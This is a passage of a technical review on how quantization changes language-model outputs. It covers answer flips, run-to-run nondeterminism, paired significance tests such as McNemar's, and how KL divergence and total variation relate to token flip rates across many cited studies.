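$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A decision with no margin flips half the time, one with a margin of $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of $2\sigma$ flips about 2% of the time. The formula has no adjustable constant, because $\sigma$ comes from comparing the two sets of scores without looking at which decisions flipped.

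In 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, typically by 20 to 45%, so it is better for finding where flips occur than for counting them. It underestimated flips for one language model that judged answers by writing "A" or "B". The formula predicted that 23.6% of that model's decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of those flips had margins of 3 to 5 times $\sigma$, where a bell curve allows almost none.

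The same reasoning works for single tokens. Let $\rho$ be the share of token positions per unit of margin near zero, where margin is measured in log-probability, and let $d$ be the average size of the change in margin. A change of size $d$ towards a tie flips every position whose margin was below $d$, or about $\rho d$ of all positions. Half of the changes widen the margin instead, so the rate of token flips is about $\rho d/2$. For example, if 10% of tokens have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compression changes margins by 0.2 on average, about 1% of tokens flip. Almeida Felicio checked this estimate on five collections of text, and the measured rates were typically 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rates.

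The original model's confidence is therefore a good predictor of which answers compression will change. The original version of a 9-billion-weight model from the same Cloudflare family gave its first choice a probability below 70% on only 16% of the questions. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, those questions accounted for all the answers that changed in the gentler of two 8-bit copies, 90% of those that changed with Q4_K_M and 86% with NVFP4. The NVFP4 copy changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original had given a probability of at least 90%.

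Compression can flip an answer with a narrow margin, but it doesn't always. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) made two 8-bit copies of an image-recognition network with the same method but used different sample images to set the rounding scales. The two copies disagreed with each other on 3.4% of test images, not much less than the 4.1% on which the first copy disagreed with the original. Which close answers flip therefore depends partly on chance details of how the copy was made, such as the choice of sample images.

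For this network, ResNet-50, Rane also found that in 90 to 97% of random pairings, depending on the conversion, an image whose answer changed had a narrower margin than one whose answer stayed the same. For EfficientNet, another image network, the figure was only 63 to 84%, where chance would give 50%. The 8-bit conversions had cut EfficientNet's accuracy by 9 to 84 points, and one of them changed 98% of all answers, including almost all the confident ones. Rane had predicted that margins would identify the changed answers under every method, but concluded that they do so only where accuracy holds up.

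### Hard tasks and small models

Compression flips more answers on hard tasks because the model more often prefers its answer by only a small margin. With the 4-bit bitsandbytes method, flip rates in the study by Dutta and colleagues ranged from 5.7% to 10.9% on MMLU and from 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA, which was easier for the models. Shewale and colleagues report the same difference for the reward models within a single benchmark, with flip rates of 12 to 13% on pairs that people designed to mislead a judge and in the low single digits on easy chat.

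The contrast is larger when the model has to write out its answer. Dutta and colleagues tested an 8-bit version of the Llama-2-70B base model on two such tasks. Compression flipped 2.1% of answers on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, and 14.3% on GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic problems. The original model had scored 82% on TriviaQA and 55% on GSM8K, so difficulty is one reason more answers flipped on GSM8K.

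Length is probably another factor, because a worked solution contains many token choices and each one can change the text that follows. If each token has an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 100-token solution has a 63% chance of at least one flip. Many flips only change the wording, but some lead to a different number. The margin of the final answer doesn't measure how close the token choices were earlier in the solution.

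Small models also usually flip more. Shewale and colleagues compared reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights from one family, all quantized with the same 4-bit method. In the smallest model, $\sigma$ was 0.34 times the spread of the margins, and 25% of decisions had margins below $2\sigma$. In the largest, $\sigma$ was 0.10 times the spread, and 7% of decisions had margins below $2\sigma$. The flip rate on the benchmark was 6.8% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest. Larger models separated good answers from bad ones more clearly relative to the noise, so fewer of their decisions were at risk.

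Compression doesn't always change fewer answers in larger models, though. NVFP4 changed slightly more answers in Cloudflare's 27-billion-weight model than in the 9-billion-weight one (1,502 compared with 1,426). In the Yi family, the larger model had more flips than the smaller one on PIQA at 8 bits.

### A 6-bit copy of a very small model

In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, on 8,398 hard multiple-choice questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and a copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8%, but the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions (about 1,330). For the 1.7-billion-weight model of the same family, the answers differed on 9.8% of the questions, again with almost no change in accuracy.

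The 15.8% includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which the flip rates given so far leave out. It also counts changes from the 8-bit copy, not from the 16-bit original, and those two differed on 5.0% of answers. Khan and T used plain rounding, without the corrections that methods such as GPTQ make, so a 6-bit copy made with such corrections would probably change fewer answers.

Heavier rounding ended the balance. At 4 bits, half of the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%, and at 3 bits accuracy was close to chance.

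Some answers changed even though the 8-bit copy strongly favoured one option. On a question about the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view of justice, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong option a probability of 89%, and the 6-bit copy gave it 36%. On an easy science question about water vapour, the probability of the right answer fell from 82% to 31%. Rounding to 6 bits can evidently cause large errors in a model this small, even when its average score doesn't change.

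Khan and T tested whether disagreement between two copies of a model could be used to warn users of wrong answers. It should help somewhat if compression mostly changes low-confidence answers and those answers are more often wrong. It did help, but only about as well as a measure that needs no second copy. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so chance is 0.5. The spread of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities over the options scored 0.682. The best measure of disagreement, based on how little probability the 6-bit copy gave the 8-bit copy's answer, scored 0.684. Combining disagreement with the confidence measures raised the score by less than 0.01.

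The two signals overlap because both mostly pick out uncertain answers. Disagreement could also mislead, as it did with the 3-bit copy, which was so badly damaged that it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers. One measure of the distance between the two copies' probabilities scored 0.41, worse than chance.

Khan and T also added random noise to the weights, matched in size to the error of 4-bit rounding. The noisy copies were about as informative as the rounded one, so the warning did not depend on rounding in particular. Asking the 8-bit copy the same question again with the options in a different order worked better than either, with a score of 0.732. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers would therefore do better to ask the main model twice in this way than to use a spare compressed copy.

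## Telling compression damage from run-to-run variation

Compression flips an answer when the errors it introduces are larger than the gap between the scores of the model's top two options. Ordinary computation also introduces small errors, which can flip close answers even without compression. Any comparison between an original and a compressed model includes some such flips, so the number of flips alone doesn't measure how much harm compression did.

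### Why the same model can answer differently

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. This happens because a computer rounds the result of every addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, the 16-bit format that most original models use. Just above 1, BF16 values are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it there.

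A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the batch, the set of requests it handles together. According to a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), answers vary mainly because the load on a server varies, and the batch size varies with it. The post rejects the common explanation that the parts finish in a random order, because a language model's calculations usually contain no additions whose order depends on timing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a user different answers, since the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

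Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured run-to-run variation in 32,640 token predictions by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Running the same texts twice, one at a time, gave identical results. Running them in batches of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 positions. At all 62, the two most probable tokens had been less than 0.05 apart in log-probability, as they were at only 4% of all positions. In a separate comparison of number formats, BF16 produced 320 token flips, a more precise 16-bit format 45, and a 32-bit format none.

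The effect also depended on the length of the text. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the margin at more than half of all positions, while batches of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. Finding no variation in one setting therefore doesn't rule it out in another.

Small differences matter most in long answers, where one changed token can alter everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit precision. Nine points is fewer than three problems, so part of this variation comes from the test's small size. On 500 other mathematics problems, the standard deviation was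 about 1 point.

### How many answers change without compression

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, made the most complete comparison between these changes and those caused by compression. They used 25,282 examples from the six tasks of the harder Open LLM Leaderboard. They first ran Llama-3.1-8B on eight H100 processors with the serving program vLLM. They then repeated the run, changed the software or hardware in ways that in theory should not matter, and tested six compressed versions. The table includes separate flip rates for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MATH, a set of competition problems for which the model writes out a solution.

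| Change from the first run | Accuracy change (points) | Flips, all tasks | Flips, MMLU-Pro | Flips, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Different serving software | +0.08 | 2.8% | not given | not given |
| One processor instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| Older A100 processors | +0.14 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 11.5% |
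| INT8 weights and activations | −0.02 | 7.5% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| FP8, activation scales set during the run | −0.05 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| FP8, activation scales set in advance | +0.04 | 8.7% | 7.1% | 16.0% |
| FP8 cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | 10.3% | 18.9% |

Even without compression, 1.3 to 2.8% of answers flipped between runs. In the repeated run, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH and none were on the four multiple-choice tasks, so most of the multiple-choice flips in the compressed versions are due to compression. On MATH, rerunning the model without compression produces about two-fifths as many flips as FP8 does.

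With gentle compression, changing software can matter as much as rounding, as it did in Yan and Guo's check. Even merging an adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning) into the main weights changed 0.45 to 0.68% of choices on their full benchmark, compared with 0.81 to 1.08% for the 8-bit copies.

Blagojevich and Sunderland separated more of these causes. They ran the two Cloudflare decision models on the same 2,400 decisions and counted how often the first choice changed, including from one wrong answer to another:

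| What changed | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Server restarted, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Server restarted, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Server restarted, vLLM, NVFP4 (4-bit) | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for some layers | 10 | 14 |
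| 8-bit quantization (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 8-bit quantization (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit quantization (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit quantization (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Both 4-bit formats changed far more decisions than anything else. The effect of the 8-bit format, Q8_0, was hard to tell apart from that of restarting the 4-bit server. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that changing the software would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but their results contradicted this. They tested only one type of processor, and most of the restart figures come from one pair of runs. When they started the larger NVFP4 model a third time, it differed from the second run on only 4 decisions but from the first on 22.

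Subtracting the restart changes from the total understates the changes caused by compression. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sizes combine as the square root of the sum of squares, and the share of changed answers is roughly proportional to the size of the error. By this reasoning, if 139 decisions change in total and restarts alone change 20, rounding alone changes about $\sqrt{139^2 - 20^2} \approx 138$, not 119. The measurements are consistent with this, since the three runs of the larger NVFP4 model changed 137, 139 and 137 decisions relative to the original.

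Routines whose results don't depend on batch size can remove most of this variation, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that they cut speed by about half. Running the original and compressed models in the same software, with the same batch size, removes some of the differences with a much smaller loss of speed.

### McNemar's test

The direction of the flips can show whether a model got worse. In 1947 Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two percentages measured on the same people, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to compressed models. The test uses only the $n_{10}$ correct-to-wrong flips and the $n_{01}$ wrong-to-correct flips, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores.

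Suppose the compressed model is no worse and no better than the original. A flip is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. With $n = n_{10} + n_{01}$ flips in total, the chance of at least $n_{10}$ losses is:

$$p = \sum_{k=n_{10}}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

A small $p$ means a fair coin would rarely produce so many losses, and researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The test is one-sided because it looks only for losses. For large $n$, the number of losses under a fair coin follows a bell curve with mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, which makes the test easy to do by hand.

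Two of the compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B had nearly equal flip rates but very different results:

| | FP8 cache | FP8 weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-to-wrong | 1,241 | 1,095 |
| Wrong-to-correct | 1,042 | 1,106 |
| Flip rate | 9.03% | 8.71% |
| Losses expected from a fair coin | 1,141.5 | 1,100.5 |
| Standard deviation | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| Actual losses, in standard deviations from expected | +4.2 | −0.2 |
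| $p$ | 0.00002 | 0.60 |

The FP8 cache lost 199 more answers than it gained, and chance would produce an excess that large about once in 60,000 tests. The other version gained 11 more than it lost, so it shows no sign of a drop in accuracy. This agrees with Kurtić and colleagues' conclusion that FP8 is essentially lossless on average.

The cache version's loss may not come only from storing the cache in 8 bits, because the same setting also runs the attention calculation in 8 bits. A software fault also forced Kübler and colleagues to run MATH on one processor for this version, while the original used eight. Without MATH, the cache version still lost 793 answers and gained 695 ($p \approx 0.006$).

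A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. For two models with accuracy $A$ on $N$ questions and a flip rate of $f$, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\text{separate questions: } \sqrt{\frac{2A(1-A)}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{same questions: } \sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

With 50% accuracy and 10% flips, the first formula gives a standard error $\sqrt{0.5/0.1} \approx 2.2$ times as large as the second. The first formula includes variation from drawing easy or hard questions, but both models face the same questions, so this variation cancels out of the difference. For the FP8 cache, the first formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points and the second gives 0.19. The drop of 0.79 points is therefore 1.8 standard errors under the first formula, which is borderline, and 4.2 under the second.

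The paired test can therefore detect small losses. These are the results for the other models that Kübler and colleagues tested:

| Model | Version | Accuracy change (points) | Flips | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | FP8 | −0.20 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| | INT8 | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| | FP8 cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.03 |
| | 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | near 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | FP8 | −0.09 | 6.8% | 0.31 |
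| | 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Pruned and retrained | −2.59 | 21.0% | near 0 |

The collapse of the 4-bit 70B model shows that a low $p$-value doesn't identify the cause of a loss. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same file in other software, the drop was much smaller, and they suspect a bug in vLLM.

### When the test finds nothing

A high $p$ doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares 8-bit and 3-bit copies of a 7-billion-weight model on 67 tool-use tasks in Polish. The 3-bit copy failed 7 tasks that the 8-bit copy had solved and solved 8 that it had failed, so $p$ was 1. When 15 tasks change outcome, a two-sided test gives a significant result only if at least 12 change in the same direction.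 The 3-bit copy could therefore have been several percentage points less accurate without the test detecting it. The test did detect the damage at 2 bits, where the model lost 21 tasks and gained 1.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends supporting a claim of no loss by choosing the largest acceptable difference before the test, then checking that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. For the FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.26 to +0.35 points. That would satisfy a limit of 0.5 points in either direction, but not one of 0.2 points.

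Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions this takes. For an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models differ by less than $m$:

$$N = f\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2$$

In public records of MMLU comparisons, 14% of answers typically flipped. At that rate, testing whether a compressed model scores within 2 points of its original takes 2,164 questions, and a limit of 1 point takes 8,656. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a limit in advance or included the individual answers needed to check the claim.

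The test also measures only one compressed copy, and another copy made with the same method might do better or worse. Singh compressed models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, using five different samples of calibration text. In 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher.

### Combining tasks without raising false alarms

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine results from several tasks. One of them, the pooled test, adds up the losses and gains from all tasks as if they were one large test. It works best when compression does a little harm on every task. But nearly half of the 25,282 examples come from MMLU-Pro, so a loss on a small task can barely show in the pooled result. For example, the 4-bit version of Mistral lost 5.5 points on IFEval, a 541-example test of whether a model follows instructions, but its pooled loss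 was only 0.87 points.

The largest-drop test calculates how unusual the losses are in each task $i$:

$$z_i = \frac{n_{10,i} - n_{01,i}}{\sqrt{n_{10,i} + n_{01,i}}}$$

It takes the largest of these values, then repeatedly simulates coin tosses for all the tasks to see how often chance produces a value at least as large. For the FP8 cache, the largest was 3.6, on MATH, and the test gave a $p$ of 0.0009. This approach is best at detecting damage to a single task.

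Fisher's method calculates a separate $p$ for each of the $T$ tasks and combines them as $-2\sum \ln p_i$. If no task got worse, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. In simulations, the method fell between the other two for both kinds of damage.

Testing many tasks separately can make compression appear to have damaged one when it hasn't. If compression harmed none of 20 tasks or user groups, the chance of at least one $p$ below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a $p$ below 0.0025. The simulation in the largest-drop test has a similar effect, but only for the tasks it includes.

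For example, the most lightly compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, with only its weights stored in 8 bits, lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For that task alone, $p$ is 0.004. The largest-drop test, which allows for the six tasks, gives 0.014, still below the usual threshold, while the pooled test gives 0.21. Kübler and colleagues don't list this version among those that clearly got worse, although their rule flags a model when any of the three tests is significant.

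This result is probably a false alarm. With six compressed versions of this model tested on six tasks each, the chance that at least one of the 36 comparisons would look this bad is about one in eight. The FP8 version, which rounds activations as well as weights, gained 14 answers on the same task. Using all three tests also raises the risk of a false alarm, to as much as 15% if each has a threshold of 5%, though the risk was lower in simulations. Testing on a new set of science questions would settle the matter.

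### Graded scores and smaller test sets

A coin toss can't represent a score such as word overlap, which may fall by 0.01 on one answer and 0.80 on another. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for these scores. For each example, the test subtracts the compressed model's score from the original's. If the two models are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore gives every difference a random sign, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. The $p$-value is the share of these means that are at least as large as the observed mean.

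Suppose five examples have losses of 0.30, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, which add up to 0.55. Only two of the 32 ways to assign the signs give a total of at least 0.55, so $p$ is 2/32, or about 0.06. Counting only the number of losses and gains, four and one, would give a $p$ of 0.19, because the count ignores how small the gain was.

The difference matters on real data too. On TruthfulQA, 4-bit weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average word overlap with the reference answers from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a $p$-value of 0.00001 for this drop, while counting every score above 0.5 as correct gave 0.04.

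The same test works for reasoning models, which developers often run several times on each question. The scores for each question need to be averaged before the test, because counting ten runs of one question as ten separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

McNemar's test isn't affected by questions that both models get right or both get wrong, so Kübler and colleagues also tried leaving out questions that rarely flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on a version of MMLU-Pro with written answers, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions right every time or wrong every time. Removing these should leave 6,428, although the paper reports 6,807. Either way, the shortened test was a little over half the original size and still contained 86% of the flips from 4-bit weights and 89% of those from the FP8 cache.

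The shorter test is useful for comparing many compressed versions quickly, but it leaves out the questions that the original always gets right. It would therefore miss any damage to those answers, which are the ones a user is most likely to rely on.

### What flips can prove

Kübler and colleagues present their test partly as an alternative to the flip rate, which Dutta and colleagues had proposed as a measure of compression quality. They object that Dutta and colleagues overlooked flips that occur without compression. They also argue that a limit on flips would sometimes misjudge a model. For example, a 5% limit would reject the FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lost no accuracy, and accept the INT8 version of the 70B model, which lost 0.61 points with only 4.2% flips. In their view, there is no principled way to say how many flips an undamaged model should have, but its gains should equal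 its losses.

Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a compressed model should be a "drop-in replacement" that imitates the original as closely as possible, so a large change in behaviour counts against it even if accuracy stays the same. To show that flips matter to users, they tested compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4. All six compressed versions of Llama-2-70B scored between 6.8 and 7.2 out of 10, below the original's 7.4. But several compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals. They attribute this to noise in GPT-4's scoring, and they didn't test whether any of the differences were significant.

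They also accept that flips are "only a warning" and may not lead to visible harm. They say accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the real task. Shewale and colleagues similarly write of reward models that "churn is not damage", where churn means changed decisions.

McNemar's test assesses accuracy on new questions of the same kind, while the flip rate tracks answers that users already depend on. The test found no loss of accuracy in the FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B, but that version missed 1,095 (10.2%) of the 10,728 examples that the original got right. When the original was run again, it missed 1.5% of them.

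That comparison also weakens the objection that flips have no baseline. Rerunning the original model provides one, although it has to be measured for each model, task and serving setup. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting the flip rates for reruns and for compression separately, because answers that change between identical runs indicate a server fault to fix, while answers changed by compression are a tradeoff for saving memory.

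A test of the mean can also miss the damage when a model has become clearly worse for some users. Suppose two groups of users ask 5,000 questions each. After compression, the first group loses 200 right answers and gains 50, while the second loses 50 and gains 200. Overall there are 250 losses and 250 gains, so McNemar's test detects no change. But accuracy has fallen by 3 points for the first group, and testing that group alone would give a $p$ far below 0.0001. Pooling the groups hides this drop no matter how many questions there are. Detecting it requires recording which group each question came from and testing the groups separately, with a correction for the number of groups.

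Repeated runs of a single question can help separate a lasting change from chance. If the original model is right in six of ten runs and the compressed model in five, the difference could easily be chance. If the original is right in all ten and the compressed model in none, compression has almost certainly changed the answer, even if the average score is the same.

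## Measuring how far a compressed model has moved from the original

Counting flips requires questions with known answers, and it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the probability of the right option falls from 95% to 55%, the question still counts as unchanged. Comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token avoids both problems. It works on any text without an answer key and gives a measurement at every token.

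### Three measures for one token

Suppose a text begins "The meeting is on" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Tuesday | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Write $p_v$ for the original model's probability of token $v$ and $q_v$ for the compressed model's. Then:

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v| = \frac{0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01}{2} = 0.08$$

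$$\text{KL divergence} = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v} \approx 0.0872 - 0.0645 - 0.0095 \approx 0.013$$

$$\text{token flip} = \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v p_v \neq \arg\max_v q_v\right] = 1$$

The last expression equals 1 when the two models' most probable tokens differ, as they do here, and 0 otherwise. Software averages each measure across all positions in a text, and the average of this last one is the token flip rate.

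Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, here 8%. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) recommends it because it always lies between 0 and 1 and limits how much any fixed evaluation score can change. But that limit applies to the distribution of whole responses. If two models differ by 0.01 at every step, the limit for a 300-token response is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or 95%, which is too loose to be useful.

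KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability from the original model to the compressed one, on tokens sampled from the original. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. It has no upper limit, and a single token can account for most of it if the compressed model gives that token almost no probability. A token whose probability fell from 1% to 0.001% would add 0.069 nats to the KL divergence, five times the total in the example, but only about 0.01 to the total variation.

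Swapping $p$ and $q$ also changes the KL value, because the formula above weights each token by the original model's probability. In three-token examples from *TempQuant* (2026) where the two models have different most likely tokens, sharpening the compressed model's distribution lowers the swapped KL but raises the usual one. Reports of KL values should therefore include the direction.

### Scoring both models on the same text

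Researchers usually compare two models over a long passage by giving both the same fixed text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the software records both models' next-token distributions at each position, then supplies the next token from the text regardless of what either model preferred. The text may be an existing document or a response that the original model wrote earlier.

Without teacher forcing, one changed token would give the two models different texts to continue, and later differences could come from either the compression or the new context. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses teacher forcing. On 15 responses, a quantized model preferred a different token from the original model at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%). These changes were about equally common early and late in the responses, which the paper takes as confirmation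 that errors don't build up over long sequences. But teacher forcing returns the model to the original text after every token, so the result can't show what happens when the model writes freely. At the same rate, a response of average length in this test (435 tokens) would contain about eight changed tokens, and the first could change the rest of the response.

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes how even a plausible alternative token may lead the quantized model into text that its training didn't cover. Quantization error then combines with the unfamiliar context, and the model repeats itself more and has more trouble ending its responses. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in models with a compressed KV cache, which could write long, unfinished solutions to competition mathematics problems even though KL divergence on the original model's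 text was low.

### How total variation and KL relate to token flips

Almeida Felicio used teacher forcing to measure how the three quantities relate in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The copies covered nine kinds of change: plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three pruning methods, layer removal, cache quantization and random noise. The texts included arithmetic solutions, answers to knowledge questions and Wikipedia articles, and the study covered 54 combinations of model and text.

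The ratio of token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of tokens change, whichever method compressed the model.

No theorem guarantees this. Almeida Felicio proves only that a token can't flip unless total variation at that position is at least half the probability margin. In the example above, the margin was 0.10, so a flip required a total variation of at least 0.05. The resulting limit on the flip rate is far above the rate compression caused, with the median copy reaching 16% of the limit.

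A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, with probabilities $a$ and $1-a$, and that margins in log-probability are spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of positions per unit of margin. If compression shifts margins by $d$ on average, the token flip rate is about $\rho d/2$, as in the earlier estimate. A shift of $d$ also moves about $a(1-a)d$ of probability between the two tokens. As the margin $g$ grows from zero, $a$ rises from ½ to 1 at a rate of $a(1-a)$, so:

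$$\text{mean total variation} \approx \rho d\int_0^\infty a(1-a)\,dg = \rho d\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{\rho d}{2}$$

The two quantities are equal in this case. But in real text, wide margins are less common than narrow ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. These two effects largely cancelled in the measurements.

KL behaves differently. Suppose gentler compression had halved every change in the example, giving probabilities of 0.46, 0.435 and 0.105. Total variation would halve, from 0.08 to 0.04, but KL would fall to a quarter, from 0.0131 to 0.0033. Some tokens gain exactly as much probability as others lose, so the parts of KL that are proportional to the changes cancel, leaving the squares:

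$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \frac{(q_v - p_v)^2}{p_v}$$

Token flips depend on how far the margins shift, which is proportional to the changes themselves. The token flip rate should therefore grow with the square root of KL:

$$\text{token flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Dutta and colleagues had already found that KL and flips rise together. Almeida Felicio found that flips rise roughly as the square root of KL, with fitted exponents from 0.46 to 0.58. This relation held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most copies with 4 or more bits per weight. It broke down at 2 bits, where nearly every token flipped.

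Token flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, so a reduction in KL overstates the reduction in flips. For example, versions of some Gemma-3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding had 29 to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55 to 77% as many token flips.

KL is also hard to compute accurately for the best compressed models. In the example, terms as large as 0.087 add up to 0.013, and as two models get closer, the total shrinks much faster than the terms. Rounding errors can then be larger than the total. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested a standard KL function from the software library PyTorch on two 8-bit copies of a small model. In 16-bit arithmetic, the function understated mean KL by 19% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It gave negative values, which are impossible for KL, at 30% and 12% of tokens.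 Repairing the function wasn't enough, because the probabilities it received were already rounded. Computing KL directly from the models' raw scores removed the error.

### Why KL values from different texts can't be compared

The factor $\kappa$ varied from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text. A reported KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flip. Even for a single model, changing the text changed $\kappa$ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

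Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Consider two texts of 100 tokens with the same mean KL. At each token, total variation is about 0.47 times the square root of KL, a ratio that was nearly constant in the study:

| | KL at each token | Mean KL | Mean total variation | Expected token flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.01 | 0.047 | about 5 |
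| Text B | 0.25 at 4, zero at 96 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 1 |

Arithmetic solutions resemble text B because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Wikipedia articles are closer to text A. Differences in this concentration of divergence explained 70% of the variation in the conversion from KL to token flips, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Almeida Felicio then took pairs of copies whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often each measure gave the lower value to the copy with more flips:

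| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore reliable for ranking compressed copies of one model on one text, but not for comparing numbers from separate reports. Taking the square root of KL at each token before averaging would avoid most of the problem, but reports rarely do this. For someone who can run both models on the intended task, counting the token flips is better and takes no more computation.

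Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a common scale for KL in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 texts and estimated KL from the squared differences between models, after subtracting averages. The median estimate was 0.44 bits per byte of text for 8-bit quantization and 0.49 for 4-bit, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning and 2.2 for two models picked at random.

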